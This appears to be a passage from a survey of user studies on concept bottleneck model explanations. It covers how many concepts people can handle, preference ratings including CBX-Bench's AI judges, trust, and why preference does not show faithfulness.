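Bogani and colleagues kept to six concepts partly because *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had found that people were slower and missed more concepts when given a longer list. Crowd workers looked at photographs of scenes and ticked which concepts on a list were present. With 8 concepts, they took a median of 17 seconds per photograph and recognised 72% of the concepts that were there. With 16 concepts they took 28 seconds and recognised 61%, and with 32 they took 46 seconds and recognised 57%.

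The workers then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing what share of the model's predictions each one accounted for. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. That limit reflects what people said they preferred, but recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts. A label-free CBM's 25 to 35 weights per class are close to the limit, and the five that Srivastava and colleagues propose are far below it.

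The limit may not apply directly to a chart of contributions, because the chart already contains the model's scores, whereas the workers had to judge every concept themselves. But someone who wants to check those scores against the photograph faces much the same task as the workers did.

Later studies have mostly adopted a short list without testing other lengths. Panousis and Marcos (2026) offer some indirect evidence about length in *Clarity*. They showed 50 participants the concepts that various models had used for an image, with contributions that supported the prediction in green and those that opposed it in red. Participants judged whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). The researchers used each model's average rating as a measure of trust.

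People tended to trust models more when they used fewer concepts per image, but the correlation (0.63) wasn't significant. Trust correlated much more strongly (0.94) with precision, the share of displayed concepts that human labels confirm. This suggests that a few wrong concepts may reduce trust more than a long list does. But the models differed in many ways, and the reported significance levels imply there were only eight. A cleaner experiment would use one model and vary only the number of contributions shown.

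### Contributions that people prefer

Researchers who study contributions often ask which of two explanations is better. In the second part of their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues gave workers an image and two lists, each with the five concepts that contributed most to a model's prediction. The lists left out the size of each contribution and any concept with a negative score or weight. All the models classified the image correctly, so only the explanations differed.

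Workers made 3,150 comparisons. They found the label-free CBM's list more reasonable than an ordinary network's in 64% of ratings, and more reasonable than that of an ordinary network with a sparse final layer in 65%. Many answers were noisy, and the figures rose to 74% and 79% after the researchers removed everyone who had contradicted themselves.

Karadag and colleagues built CBX-Bench on judgments of this kind. Their annotators, mostly students, saw an image, its correct class, and the predictions and top five contributions of two CBMs. They could choose either explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, for a total of 2,700 judgments.

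All three annotators agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, counting both kinds of tie as one answer. Two of the three agreed on another 56.4%, and all three differed on the remaining 12.1%. Annotators picking among the four options at random would be unanimous about 16% of the time, so the judgments aren't arbitrary, but people often disagree about what makes a good explanation.

To rate new models without more volunteers, the researchers had five AI models score each explanation from 1 to 9 and added up the scores. When people preferred one explanation over another, the totals matched their choice 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When people were unanimous, the totals matched 83.3% of the time. The researchers chose this scoring method from 21 variants because it agreed best with these same human judgments, so agreement on new explanations may be somewhat lower.

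The resulting ranking differs greatly from a ranking by accuracy. The table also includes the designs V2C-CBM and CaBM, which classifies images from written captions. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Model | Explanation score, birds | Accuracy, birds | Explanation score, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% |
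| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% |

V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on ImageNet-100 and has the lowest explanation score. The human annotators compared only the three models in the middle rows, so the top and bottom places depend entirely on the AI judges.

### Why a preference can't certify faithfulness

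A person's preference for an explanation measures how convincing it is. To judge whether it is faithful, they would need to know what the model computed, which the display doesn't show. A "red head" unit that responds to reddish bark can produce the same display as one that responds to the head, so raters would have no basis for preferring the one that responds to the head.

Raters can prefer a less faithful explanation. If a model relies on evening light to identify a bird, an accurate chart will include "sunset". Raters may reasonably find that odd and prefer a chart that leaves it out.

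The label-free CBM study gives an example of this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared their sparse model with a version that had a dense final layer. They expected workers to prefer the sparse model, but workers showed little preference. The researchers suggest that the two models often have similar top five concepts, but that these often account for 60–70% of the decision in the sparse model and only a few percent in the dense one. Workers saw five plausible concept names for both models. When they gave reasons for their choices, they selected relevance to the image about 80% of the time and informativeness only about 30%.

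AI judges have the same problem because they see the same display. The instructions for the CBX-Bench judges include a "Concept Faithfulness" criterion, but it has them assess whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which is about how the explanation looks. Karadag and colleagues caution that a top rank doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful.

Trust has the same weakness. Panousis and Marcos asked participants whether the model was right, but average trust didn't rise with the model's accuracy (the correlation was −0.47, which isn't significant with so few models). One of their bird models was 83.2% accurate, but human labels confirmed only 15% of its active concepts. Another was 77.5% accurate, with 54% confirmed. People who trust a model because its concepts look right would tend to trust the second, less accurate model more. The published averages don't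 show whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones on individual images, which matters more to someone using a model.

Raters' preferences are still useful for finding bad explanations. A rater can see that a concept isn't in the picture or has nothing to do with the class, and such mistakes often point to a faulty concept score or a badly chosen list of concepts. An explanation that passes this check still needs to be tested on the model.

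### Predicting what the model will do

Asking people to predict the model's output is a more demanding test than asking what they like. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations* (2025) describes such a test for text classifiers. Participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help, then used a chart of concept contributions to predict the model's answers. The first step is important because the models classified 80–90% of the texts correctly, so someone who ignored the chart and classified every text correctly would still predict 80–90% of the outputs.

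A chart of contributions also comes close to revealing the model's prediction. If the bars favour one class, a reader can name the prediction without learning anything that would apply to the next text. A global explanation, such as a row of weights, allows a better test because people can study it first and then predict the model's output on inputs they haven't seen.

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed workers a weighted formula for each of four scene classes. A formula might add 4.2 points to "bedroom" for a bed and subtract 1.5 for a coffee table. As workers ticked the concepts in a photograph, the interface updated the four totals, and the workers then guessed which class the model had predicted. The class with the highest final total matched the model's prediction 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. Workers who saw example images of each class instead of formulas guessed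 correctly 60.0% of the time and took less time.

This barely tested whether people can read weights, because the interface did the arithmetic and a worker could pick the highest total without looking at a single weight. The formulas also weren't part of the model. The researchers had fitted them to predict an ordinary network's outputs from human concept labels, and they used only photographs on which the formula and the network agreed. Ticking every concept correctly would therefore have given 100% accuracy, so the errors in the totals came from workers failing to recognise concepts.

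*ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure that would suit class weights better. A person, or a language model standing in for one, sees a global explanation and some examples with the classifier's predictions, in that order, then predicts the classifier's output on new examples. The score is the share of correct predictions. Repeating the test without the explanation would show how much the explanation adds.

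No study described here had people predict a CBM's behaviour from its actual concept-to-class weights, so this level of explanation remains largely untested with users. In the two-species example, many readers would probably misread the positive "red head" weight for species B as meaning that a redder head makes B more likely, when it makes B slightly less likely. Researchers could ask people how a redder head affects the prediction, once with the raw weights and once with the differences between classes, to find out which version people can use.
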